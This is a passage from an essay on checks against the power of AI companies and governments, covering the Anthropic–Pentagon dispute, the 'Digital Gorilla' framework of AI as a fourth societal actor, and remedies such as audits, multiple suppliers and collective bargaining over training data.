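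Competition among suppliers made Anthropic's refusal less effective. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", though as the head of a competitor he was not a neutral judge. Having several suppliers protects a government from coercion by any one company, but it also means that no one company can stop the government from doing something terrible.

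The UN's human rights chief complained in November that the world governs AI in an almost mediaeval way, with power in the hands of a few tech barons, according to AFP's *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* (2026). Mediaeval barons often oppressed the people beneath them, but in 1215 a group of them forced King John of England to accept Magna Carta. Companies that can refuse a government's demands may sometimes similarly protect people who can't. Few would want to depend on this protection, though, because the barons acted mainly in their own interest.

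In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues treat advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They claim only that some systems already make important decisions, such as who gets a loan, with little human involvement, not that AI is conscious or deserves rights. They want each of the four actors to limit the others, with authority spread over many institutions as it is in a federal country. To see where this balance is weakening, they trace five kinds of power among the actors: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical.

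Counting AI as a fourth actor makes most sense when it doesn't do what its owner wants. Claude's refusals of government tasks came partly from its training and didn't need an Anthropic employee to approve each one, so it is fair to say the model itself was limiting the state. But if an AI system reliably obeys its owner, counting it as a separate actor could be misleading. A company with 10 million obedient AI workers is one very powerful actor, and its executives would gladly blame the AI for what they told it to do. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also limit their proposals to liberal democracies, which leaves out China.

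### Matching remedies to checks

Most proposals for restraining AI firms strengthen one check and do little for the others.

| Remedy | Whom it strengthens | What it wouldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust enforcement | Competitors and customers | Work quickly, or limit what AI can do |
| Public compute | Universities and governments that want their own AI | Protect people from the government that owns it |
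| Independent audits | Regulators, courts and investors | Make a company change anything |
| Several suppliers for government | The government as a customer | Limit the government |
| Collective bargaining over data | Writers, researchers and users | Bind a company that can manage without their data |

Audits should probably come first, because the other checks depend on the information they produce. Regulators can't order a company to fix a risk they don't know about, and investors can't price it in. Audits are also cheap. Building enough public compute to compete with frontier developers is expensive, but a much smaller public data centre could let universities and regulators test models that companies have already built, so regulators wouldn't have to take a developer's word for what its model can do.

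Having several AI suppliers helps a government avoid depending on one company, and it is one of the main safeguards against a coup by a developer's leaders. But the Pentagon dispute shows that having several suppliers is not enough without laws on what the government may do with AI, whoever supplies it. If Congress had banned the mass surveillance of Americans that worried Anthropic, the company's contract terms would have mattered much less.

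Collective bargaining over data is less familiar. Vincent and colleagues note that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. The people who gain most are those who can collect and process a great deal of it, and AI makes them much better at this. If this continues, Vincent and colleagues expect wealth and power to gather in very few hands, while journalists and researchers have less and less reason to produce anything new.

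A single producer of training data has little bargaining power. Suppose a developer trains a model on the work of 1,000 newspapers, each of which adds a thousandth of the value. The developer can ignore one newspaper's refusal to take part because it loses only 0.1 percent, but if all 1,000 refuse together, it loses everything they contribute and has a reason to negotiate. Vincent and colleagues want trusted organisations to bargain on behalf of such groups. Besides negotiating payment, these organisations could demand reports on how a company uses the data or forbid particular uses.

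The plan is weakened by the fact that developers have already trained on most public writing and can't easily remove it from their models. They also improve their models by having them practise tasks, which requires less new writing. Bargaining would work better for information that doesn't exist yet, such as next year's news, new scientific measurements, and the records that people create by using AI products. Groups would also have to stop members from leaving to sell their data separately, as unions have always had to do with labour.

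Competition law is an obstacle here too, because 1,000 newspapers that agree on terms resemble a cartel. Vincent and colleagues ask regulators to protect such groups with "safe harbor" rules. This is easier to justify than letting the developers coordinate a slowdown. Newspapers that bargain together would still be much weaker than the companies they face, while an agreement among the four largest developers would leave their customers with almost no alternatives.
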